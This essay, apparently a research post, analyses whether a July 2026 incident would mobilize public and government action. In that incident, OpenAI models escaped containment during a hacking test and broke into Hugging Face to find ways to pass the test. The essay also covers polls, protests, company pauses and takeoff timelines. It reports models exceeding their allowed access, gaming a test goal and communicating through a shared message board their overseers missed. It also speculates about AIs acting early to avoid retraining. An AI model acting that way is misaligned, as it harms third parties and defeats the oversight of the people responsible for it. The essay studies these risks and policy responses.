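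In a fast takeoff, AI would also take over directing and checking the work, perhaps within weeks. Researchers who plan to force a pause by threatening to leave would then have to make the threat early, while the company still needs them.

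## What followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the systems meant to contain them during an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, to look for ways to pass the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

The break-in is the closest thing so far to a test of how people respond to an AI warning shot. The test is imperfect because the harm was small and several other events that summer and autumn, including public warnings from AI researchers and a war with Iran, could also have changed people's minds.

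### How the incident became public

The public learned who was responsible about ten days after the models first took control of Hugging Face servers on July 11. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company, which didn't yet know whose system it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to the attack the next day and said so publicly on July 21.

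The delay is much longer when measured from the first signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of the company's teams saw models getting onto the internet without permission in late May, eight weeks before the disclosure. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realize how significant this was.

The public might have waited even longer if the models had attacked only OpenAI. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and called in law enforcement, so OpenAI couldn't have kept the whole incident secret.

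OpenAI described the incident more seriously after five weeks than it did at first. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) called it an unprecedented cyber incident and said the models had been pursuing "a rather narrow testing goal". On August 26, it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Between the two statements, OpenAI said on July 28 that the models had also used accounts on four other services, and Fortune (2026) confirmed that Modal Labs was one of the companies affected.

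The information came out in stages, which gave journalists several reasons to return to the story. But the most alarming interpretation came probably after the first burst of attention had passed. Page views after a sudden event usually lose most of their surge within about two weeks.

People also drew different lessons from the incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it showed that defenders everywhere needed broad access to AI. His company had tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, so it used an openly available model. OpenAI concluded that developers needed stronger safeguards, and campaigners used the incident to argue for regulation. The incident was ambiguous enough for people to keep the views they already had, as they did after Three Mile Island.

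### The first 19 weeks

This timeline counts from July 21, when OpenAI took responsibility:

- **July 21 (day 0).** OpenAI tightens its internal controls "at the cost of research velocity".
- **July 24 (day 3).** By now, people in the industry are demanding more detail.
- **July 28 (day 7).** Staff at the leading developers publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
- **August 10 (day 20).** Senator Bernie Sanders sends a letter. Members of Congress also respond with bills.
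- **August 18 (day 28).** OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training.
- **August 26 (day 36).** OpenAI publishes its full technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, publish an independent investigation.
- **September 20 (day 61).** OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumes on October 1.
- **November 16 (day 118).** California sues OpenAI.
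- **November 30 (day 132).** Anthropic announces that it has delayed training its next model.

OpenAI accepted a burden on the day it disclosed its role, long before any government could have forced it to. Politicians also acted quickly, but a single legislator can write a letter or introduce a bill without the majority needed to pass a law.

California took nearly 17 weeks to sue OpenAI, even though it didn't have to wait for Congress. According to the Los Angeles Times (2026), the state alleged that OpenAI had endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards. A lawsuit can put pressure on a company from the day a state files it, but a court may take years to decide it.

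### What changed in the polls

Most Americans were worried about AI two months after the disclosure, but it isn't clear that they were more worried than before. In a poll on September 24–27, Quinnipiac University found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Thirty percent wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted the companies to slow down.

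In the same pollster's September survey, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March. This is the best direct comparison of opinion before and after the break-in, and it shows no increase in worry.

However, someone can think AI may one day threaten humanity and still find it useful at work. A break-in at a software company gives such a person little reason to change their answer about daily life. The question about survival would have been a better test if Quinnipiac had also asked it just before the incident.

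Other September polls also found that people wanted slower AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on September 18 that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reported on an AP-NORC poll from September 24–28 in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.

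These polls came too late to isolate the effect of the break-in. By then, news of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had reached a very large audience, and the heads of some AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Quinnipiac introduced its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. Even a clear rise in concern since spring could have come from any of these.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. This increase may matter for protest, but it could have happened at any point in those 20 months, including before the July break-in.

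Opinion on local data centers again changed more clearly than general attitudes did. In Quinnipiac's polls, opposition to an AI data center in people's own community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September. Other polls had shown opposition rising before July, so the break-in probably wasn't the main cause.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's panel would allow a better test, because its June–July interviews ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. Another round could show which members had changed their minds since the incident. Researchers could also compare members who had heard of the break-in with those who hadn't, though people who follow the news closely may differ in other ways.

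### Most people may not have heard about it

A poll can stay flat after an event because the news didn't trouble people or because they never heard it. Focus groups run by the research firm Engagious suggest that many people hadn't heard about the break-in.

Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests, on July 28–29 and on August 13 and 20, in which conservative and liberal men and women listened to messages about AI risk and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most participants in the second round, held three to four weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, hadn't heard of the Hugging Face incident before the session. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, nearly everyone in France had heard of the accident.

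Many participants were horrified when they learned about the break-in. In the first round, Engagious had argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the break-in, which it says had a "sizable persuasive effect". Future dangers that had sounded speculative now seemed plausible to participants.

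The comparison between the rounds isn't a proper experiment, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including a weak argument about AI making people dumber, and acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. Engagious was trying to find an effective case for safety rules, and people in a focus group have to listen to a story they might ignore at home. Still, the results suggest that the event was alarming enough to persuade people and that most of them hadn't heard about it.

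A small calculation shows how this could produce a flat poll. In simplified form,

change in the national figure = h × e

where h is the share of the public that has heard of an event, and e is the average change in opinion among those people. Two polls of about 1,200 people must differ by at least four points before the change is distinguishable from chance. If a third of the country has heard of the break-in, it must change opinion by about 12 points among those people to reach that threshold. If nearly everyone has heard of it, four points is enough.

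So the September result doesn't rule out a substantial effect on people who followed the story. But it also doesn't mean that publicity alone would have caused a large national change, because people who hear a short news item will probably react less strongly than people who have just spent several minutes on the subject in a focus group.

Participants in the second round often compared the break-in to films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Bauer and colleagues emphasized memories of past nuclear accidents. People have few AI accidents to remember, so they seem to use fiction instead. Fiction helps them picture the danger, but could also make it easier to dismiss.

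In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious tested, including government testing of AI systems and a duty to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. If support is already this widespread, a warning shot has limited room to increase it. To have much effect, it would have to make people care about this issue more than they care about other issues.

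### AI was a minor issue in the midterms

The break-in didn't make AI a leading issue in the November congressional elections. In an AP-NORC poll conducted October 8–12 and reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35% of adults included AI among the most important issues for their vote. Far more included the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%).

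The economy, health care and the Iran war also led Gallup's October ranking of voters' issues (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In that survey, 47% of registered voters called the situation in Iran extremely important to their vote, compared with 30% for data center construction.

A result of 30% or 35% in October doesn't show that AI became more important over the summer. In June, 1% of voters picked AI as the country's biggest issue, but the October questions let people name several issues.

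Rising prices may also have hidden an increase in concern about AI. Khatib (2026), in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*, reports that energy prices were 20.4% higher in September than a year earlier. By Wlezien's reasoning, AI could keep the same rank even if people cared about it more.

Neither party gained much of an advantage either. In the September AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Politicians could see that people were unhappy, but not that voters would reward one party for acting.

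### The marches stayed small

Campaigners had marched about AI safety in London in February and San Francisco in March, so the movement already had organizers and some experience before the break-in. They marched in San Francisco again in July.

This movement stayed small in the months after the incident. About two dozen people protested on September 17, eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. There were other AI safety protests in September, and in early October Fortune published a photograph of what it described as a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a city council hearing on AI safety.

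Marches in several cities followed on November 14, almost 17 weeks after the disclosure. That delay isn't unusual, but a huge crowd marched in Washington within six weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, and nothing similar followed the break-in.

The November marches are also weak evidence of a delayed reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. Coxon's warning and OpenAI's second pause had both happened since July, and campaigners might have marched that autumn even if none of these events had occurred. A large crowd wouldn't show which of them had brought people out.

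The conditions that helped earlier movements were mostly missing in September, which fits the small turnout. Few people knew about the incident, it hadn't hurt anyone they could identify with, and no official was about to make a decision that protesters could try to stop. The hearing in New York gave them only a small opportunity of this kind.

Some worried people may also think that nothing they do will matter. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), feared that self-driving trucks would take his job and mentioned the film in which robots turn on people, but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". This is only one driver's view, but it fits Opp's account of why many discontented people don't protest.

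### Why the companies slowed down

OpenAI's pauses came in the months after the break-in, but that doesn't mean public pressure caused them. There are at least six possible explanations, and each predicts different timing:

| Explanation | When a pause should come |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | Within days of its discovery, and again after any further incident |
| Internal tests of Astra, OpenAI's next major model | When the tests reveal a new ability, whatever is in the news |
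| Pressure from staff | Soon after resignations, letters or threats to leave |
| Pressure from senators | Soon after a letter, or before a hearing or vote |
| Planned share offerings | Before the company has to describe its risks to investors |
| Public opinion | After polls shift, or when the company expects them to |

The incident itself best explains OpenAI's first measures. The company tightened its controls by July 21, two days after detecting the suspicious activity, and later listed delays to its most advanced training among its responses. Polls, protests and senators could not have had much influence that quickly.

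The pause announced on August 18 is harder to explain. It may have been part of the delays OpenAI had already begun, but the announcement came four weeks after the disclosure. OpenAI's August 26 account gives the incident and Astra's capabilities as separate reasons for its new safeguards, so the company might have slowed some work that month even without the break-in.

The August date is also consistent with the departures of several people who had led safety work, and with Sanders's letter, which came eight days before the announcement. But the letter, the resignations, a long investigation and a powerful new model all came within a few weeks, so the timing alone isn't enough to tell which mattered most. President Trump also opposed a slowdown, so senators couldn't credibly threaten OpenAI with a new law soon.

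The second pause has a clearer trigger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company stopped on September 20 after a research model gained limited internet access. The incident explanation predicts this, since a similar problem led to another stop. The pause also came 12 days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and the attention he drew may have made OpenAI more cautious about a problem it would have handled quietly a year earlier.

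Planned share offerings could have encouraged the companies either to pause or to keep going. An uncontained model can lead to lawsuits like California's, which could scare off investors, but so could a long pause that lets a rival get ahead. A short pause with a published end date might address both concerns. To test this explanation, researchers would need to compare the companies' internal decisions with the dates when they prepared their offerings.

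Of the possible explanations for OpenAI's two pauses, measured public opinion fits the timing worst. Both pauses began before the Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls in late September, and most of the Engagious participants in August hadn't heard of the break-in. OpenAI could still have been responding to a backlash it expected, as Merkel did before the election in Baden-Württemberg. But that election was 13 days away, whereas OpenAI faced nothing comparable and ChatGPT was still gaining users.

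Much of this evidence comes from statements by OpenAI, which has reasons to present a pause as a responsible safety decision rather than a concession. Its account of the trigger in September is specific enough to be fairly credible. Its account of August does less to rule out influence from staff and politicians.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The decision came 19 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but in June, before the break-in, Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause. The break-in may have strengthened the case for a policy the company already favored.

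### How much time a pause gains

A pause at one company can delay the whole field by much less time than the pause lasts. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modeled Anthropic's decision and estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. On that estimate, each week of delay postpones them by half a day at most.

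One likely reason is that Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so it should start the delayed training with better methods. Another is competition. If A is the day on which one developer would reach a dangerous capability, B is the day on which its closest rival would, and d is the length of the first developer's delay, then

time gained = min(A + d, B) − min(A, B)

where min means the earlier of two dates. Suppose, for example, that the first developer would get there on day 400 and its rival on day 403. A delay of 42 days moves the first developer to day 442, but the rival still arrives on day 403, so the world gains three days. If the rival is already ahead, the delay gains nothing.

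If both companies wait 42 days, they arrive on days 442 and 445, and the world gains the full six weeks. Political pressure on every leading developer at once could therefore be worth far more than the same pressure on one of them, though it would also have to reach developers in China.

A six-week pause that barely delays dangerous capabilities may still prevent an accident if the company uses the time to fix its security. After its second pause, OpenAI changed its systems so that its most advanced training no longer has live internet access. This lowers the risk at OpenAI of another incident like the Hugging Face break-in, but not at other companies.

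## Whether an AI warning shot would mobilize the public in time

A more destructive incident than the Hugging Face break-in might mobilize far more people, and some of those who fear advanced AI are counting on one. Their hope rests on five premises:

1. A warning shot happens while people can still control the most capable AI.
2. The public finds out about it soon afterwards.
3. People see it as a sign of a greater danger.
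4. Enough of them act.
5. Their action leads to decisions that reduce the danger before it is too late.

If each of the five premises has a 70% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. This estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because officials and developers can act without waiting for the public to mobilize. But it shows that an argument can be plausible at every step and still probably fail.

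### Whether a warning would come early enough

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to defeat humanity wouldn't make clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down. Any warning shot would therefore have to come from a much weaker AI.

Faster AI progress could leave little time for a warning shot to mobilize the public. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if AI systems help build their successors, each release could be a much larger improvement on the last. Society would then lose the chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful systems. Suppose, on an invented scale, that an AI can cause a visible disaster once it reaches 40 and that people can no longer stop it once it reaches 100. Starting from 30, releases that each add 10 points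 would put six systems in that range, while a single jump to 110 would skip it entirely.

On the other hand, current AI has very uneven abilities, which makes failed attempts more likely. A model could be excellent at hacking but bad at judging how closely people are watching it. It might also act too early if it expects its developer to retrain or replace it. OpenAI's models were skilled enough to break into another company but not to avoid notice, so at least one warning shot has come early, though another is less certain to come during a takeoff.

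### Whether people would find out

A developer can't disclose a problem it hasn't noticed. Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company discovered this only after the Hugging Face break-in.

Sometimes the disaster would be obvious but AI's part in it wouldn't. If somebody used AI to design a virus, the virus might carry no trace of that. Researchers still can't agree on where COVID-19 came from. The AI developer's records might contain the evidence, but an attacker could spread the work across several accounts or run an openly available model on private computers.

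Cyberattacks are easier to attribute to AI, because AI agents can leave signs such as activity too fast for any person. Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it before it knew whose system it was.

### Whether people would see a greater danger

Some campaigners argue that an event can warn people only if they already have some idea of what it would mean. Suppose an AI that schedules trains in several countries causes four crashes in a month. Investigators first blame a cable, a driver and a software update, and newspapers discuss underfunded railways. Three months later an engineer traces all four crashes to the AI, but by then most people have settled on another explanation and stopped following the story.

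The Engagious focus groups are evidence against the strictest version of this claim, since many people who hadn't heard of the break-in were alarmed by a short account of it, though they did need someone to give them that account. People may not need to understand the danger in advance if they hear a clear explanation within days, before they settle on a different one.

People may also get used to AI incidents. *If Anyone Builds It* calls this the "Lemoine effect", after the Google engineer who argued in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. Each attempt by an AI to escape would be only slightly more serious than the last, so it would seem familiar. Nuclear power is a partial counterexample, since Chernobyl caused a larger reaction than Three Mile Island. But Chernobyl was far worse and came seven years later, whereas AI incidents could come every few weeks.

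Some skeptics say that even a disaster would hardly change their minds. In a study of people who disagreed about AI risk, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, the skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 0.1%. They said that a series of incidents killing 100,000 people or doing $10 billion in damage would raise it only to 0.25%. But they may have underestimated their own reactions. The Dutch panel study of Chernobyl found that people were poor judges of how much the accident had already changed their attitudes, and predicting a reaction to a hypothetical event is probably harder.

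### How alarm could speed up a race

Even if people took an incident seriously, they might want more AI instead of less. Many Americans knew vaguely that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and had tested a long-range missile in August 1957. When it launched the satellite Sputnik that October, they felt how much this mattered and responded by trying to get ahead. Within a year Congress had passed one law creating NASA and another putting large sums into education, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, had tripled.

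Sputnik was a rival's success, so the obvious response was to compete. An American model that escaped its developer's control would be a failure at home and might lead to more restraint. But if the first alarming event were a Chinese AI system taking control of American computers, people would probably be angrier at China than at AI. President Trump already opposes a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage.

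An attack can also create demand for better defenses. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, and developers then say they must hurry to build an AI that can stop the next pandemic. That argument could persuade people because it wouldn't be absurd. Hugging Face's chief executive drew a similar lesson from the July break-in.

This uncertainty is a reason to prepare as well as to be pessimistic. If the same event could lead to either a race or a slowdown, people who are ready to explain it may strongly influence which one follows.

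### Whether governments would act

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, used COVID-19 as a test of how governments respond. In early 2021 he had urged people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to persuade governments to act sensibly on biological risks. His main example was a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more infectious. He saw this as practice for AI, and it should have been much easier because few researchers did this work, governments often funded it, and no large industry depended on it. The pandemic had killed millions of people, yet he wrote that the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing".

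Readers who disagreed with Soares pointed out that governments had responded well to other dangers. The United States helped secure the former Soviet Union's weapons, for example, and governments prepared for the Y2K computer bug and set up systems to track asteroids. One reader who defended Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

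Another reader objected that campaigners normally expect a major reform to take six to ten years, so Soares had judged the response too early. Later events partly support the objection. By 2025, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, Trump was preparing to crack down on gain-of-function research, and in May he ordered a halt to some federal funding. But *If Anyone Builds It* reported in August 2025 that the research was continuing largely unrestricted worldwide. A partial response in one country after five years would be far too late for a fast AI takeoff.

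A more optimistic reply is that AI threatens politicians' own lives. They can usually survive a disaster and pass a law afterwards, but an AI that escaped all control might kill them. If they understood this, they might act before a catastrophe, much as governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had tested one.

Both comparisons have problems. Governments that understood the power of nuclear weapons tried to build them, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but couldn't agree on the terms. COVID-19 also threatened leaders personally, and put Britain's prime minister in intensive care in April 2020, but it didn't lead to a ban on risky virus research. Personal danger can make leaders pay attention, but they also have to agree on the cause and trust their rivals to accept the same limits.

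### How long a takeoff might last

How much time the public would have to mobilize depends on how quickly AI improves once it can do most of the work of improving itself. Forecasters disagree about this, and they start counting from different milestones.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the period from when AI can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff to superintelligence, defined as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance that this period lasts less than a year at 30% and less than three years at 60%. The model alone gave 26% and 43%. He raised both figures mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, factories and the wider economy.

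In this model, much depends on whether each doubling in the speed of AI research takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D weeks and each later one takes b times as long as the previous one, then n doublings take

total = D × (1 − bⁿ)/(1 − b)

Suppose a takeoff needs five steps, the first takes 10 weeks, and each later step takes b times as long as the one before. The total is about 28 weeks if b is 0.7 and about 74 weeks if b is 1.2. When the forecasters let AI improve only at choosing research directions and experiments, b was 1.2 in the median case, but it was below 1 in 38% of their simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. More computing power and better coding would speed up the takeoff further.

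*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the same group, lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs. The forecasters had previously left out the time a developer needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better methods. They also clarified that their timelines assume AI advances as fast as is technically possible, so a successful public response would lengthen them.

Ord's work also suggests that training time matters. He defines "generation time" as the time AI takes to complete one cycle of improving its successor, and shows that growth can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless this time shrinks rapidly toward zero. A dangerous takeoff is still possible without that. If each generation takes four weeks, a twelve-week takeoff would include only three generations, but three very large jumps might be enough.

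METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses deliberately conservative assumptions. In its median forecast, AI doesn't automate more than 99% of AI research until late 2032. Even so, in most of its simulations, AI becomes 1,000 to 10 million times more efficient by 2035.

Experts once expected a much slower path to superintelligence. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey first published in 2016, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within 30 years. The survey counted from AI that could do most human professions, while Lifland's forecast starts from automated coding, a less advanced point, so his forecast is faster than the figures alone suggest.

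None of these forecasts is very reliable. Another AI Futures Project forecaster called the group's model the best available, but said he trusted its predictions of how fast a takeoff would be less than its predictions of when one would begin.

### Comparing the lag with the time left

The total lag can be written as

total lag = disclosure + attention + organization + decision

In the 2018 Google walkout, for example, attention and organization together took seven days, and the company took another seven to decide. If disclosure had taken ten days, as it did for OpenAI after its models took control of Hugging Face's servers, the whole process would have taken 24 days.

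The table below adds the same ten days to the lags in five earlier cases. The last three columns show how much of a takeoff would remain after the decision if the warning shot came on the takeoff's first day. All figures are in days.

| Response | Case | Lag after disclosure | Total lag | 12-week takeoff | One-year takeoff | Three-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users win new contract terms | OpenAI's Pentagon deal | 3 | 13 | 71 | 352 | 1,082 |
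| Staff win a concession | Google walkout | 14 | 24 | 60 | 341 | 1,071 |
| Developer announces a pause | OpenAI, August 2026 | 28 | 38 | 46 | 327 | 1,057 |
| Legislature passes a mostly prepared law | German nuclear phase-out | 111 | 121 | 37 late | 244 | 974 |
| Legislature passes a slower law | US aircraft certification | about 640 | about 650 | 566 late | 285 late | 445 |

In a three-year takeoff, even the slower law arrives in time. In a one-year takeoff, a government can succeed if it has most of the law ready, but a late warning makes this much harder. A warning halfway through leaves about 182 days, 61 more than the German timetable requires. In a twelve-week takeoff, only users, staff, developers and officials with existing emergency powers could act soon enough.

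Even a timely decision may not be enough. Users and employees have won quick concessions mostly when the firm had little to give up, and stopping a takeoff would mean giving up a great deal. One company's pause would also have little effect if its rivals were close behind. Amodei wrote that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

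A fast response, such as pressure from staff, could allow more time for a slower one, such as legislation. In the twelve-week case, a law passed on the German timetable would come 37 days late. If staff pressure led every leading developer to stop all work on more capable AI for six weeks, the law would pass with five days to spare. Delaying a single training run would help much less, because research would continue.

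Some steps can also run in parallel, whereas the earlier example of a 17-week response added them together. If officials, organizers and the public all start as soon as they hear the news, the response takes ten weeks, with two for disclosure and eight for the government's decision, the longest of the other steps. Germany's government acted this way in 2011, when it suspended the reactor extensions before the large marches took place.

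Public pressure can't begin until people hear about the danger. OpenAI's first sign of trouble came about eight weeks before it told the public. With the same delay in a twelve-week takeoff, a staff concession as fast as Google's would come 14 days before the takeoff ended, and a law as fast as Germany's would come almost 12 weeks after it ended.

A developer could also keep its most capable AI entirely for its own research. The public might then see only older models and have no reason to think progress had sped up. Employees who knew could still act, so secrecy would make them more important, but AI would be making them easier to replace at the same time.

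### What could shorten the lag

Existing organizations can shorten the delay before people protest by weeks or more, as the difference between the German and Japanese protests after Fukushima suggests. They do so only if they also have many people who are willing to come. AI safety groups already had organizers in July 2026, but their marches stayed small.

Governments can also move faster when campaigners agree on a demand in advance. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions that the United States overthrew Iraq's government after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because some officials already wanted to, even though Iraq had little to do with the attacks. A small AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials already favored one. The example also shows that prepared people can use an event to justify a response that doesn't address its cause.

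AI campaigners already have proposals. On July 9, 2026, twelve days before OpenAI took responsibility for the break-in, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would slow research, make developers more open and spread power among more companies and countries. About a week after *Pacing the Frontier* came out, the group also proposed tentative rules for the United States in *How to pace the US frontier*.

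Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", whereas Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. A legislator who wanted to act the day after a disaster would have to choose between these positions. Campaigners could save time by settling on one emergency measure that both sides would accept, even if they still disagreed about the long-term plan.

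Rules already in effect before an incident could gain time without public mobilization. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay with the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. They found the result disappointing, but 126 days is slightly longer than the German parliament needed to act after Fukushima. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying, would delay ASI by 37 days. The waits don't gain more time because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates depend on the same uncertain takeoff model, and a company that waited alone could fall behind.

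Governments could also decide in advance what would trigger a response. Ord's list of possible restrictions includes monthly speed limits and enforced pauses at set levels of capability. A trigger would spare officials a long argument about whether an event was serious enough, but there is little evidence yet that governments would keep to it when a pause became expensive.

Faster disclosure is a smaller change. A rule requiring developers to report serious incidents within three days would have made OpenAI's role public a week sooner only if the company had known about its role, which it didn't discover until July 20. Finding problems sooner could save much more time than reporting them sooner. Amodei has proposed that independent evaluators work inside frontier developers with roughly the same access as employees, and Lifland supports the idea. Such evaluators might have noticed the models'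 message board months earlier, although OpenAI's own staff had that access and missed it.
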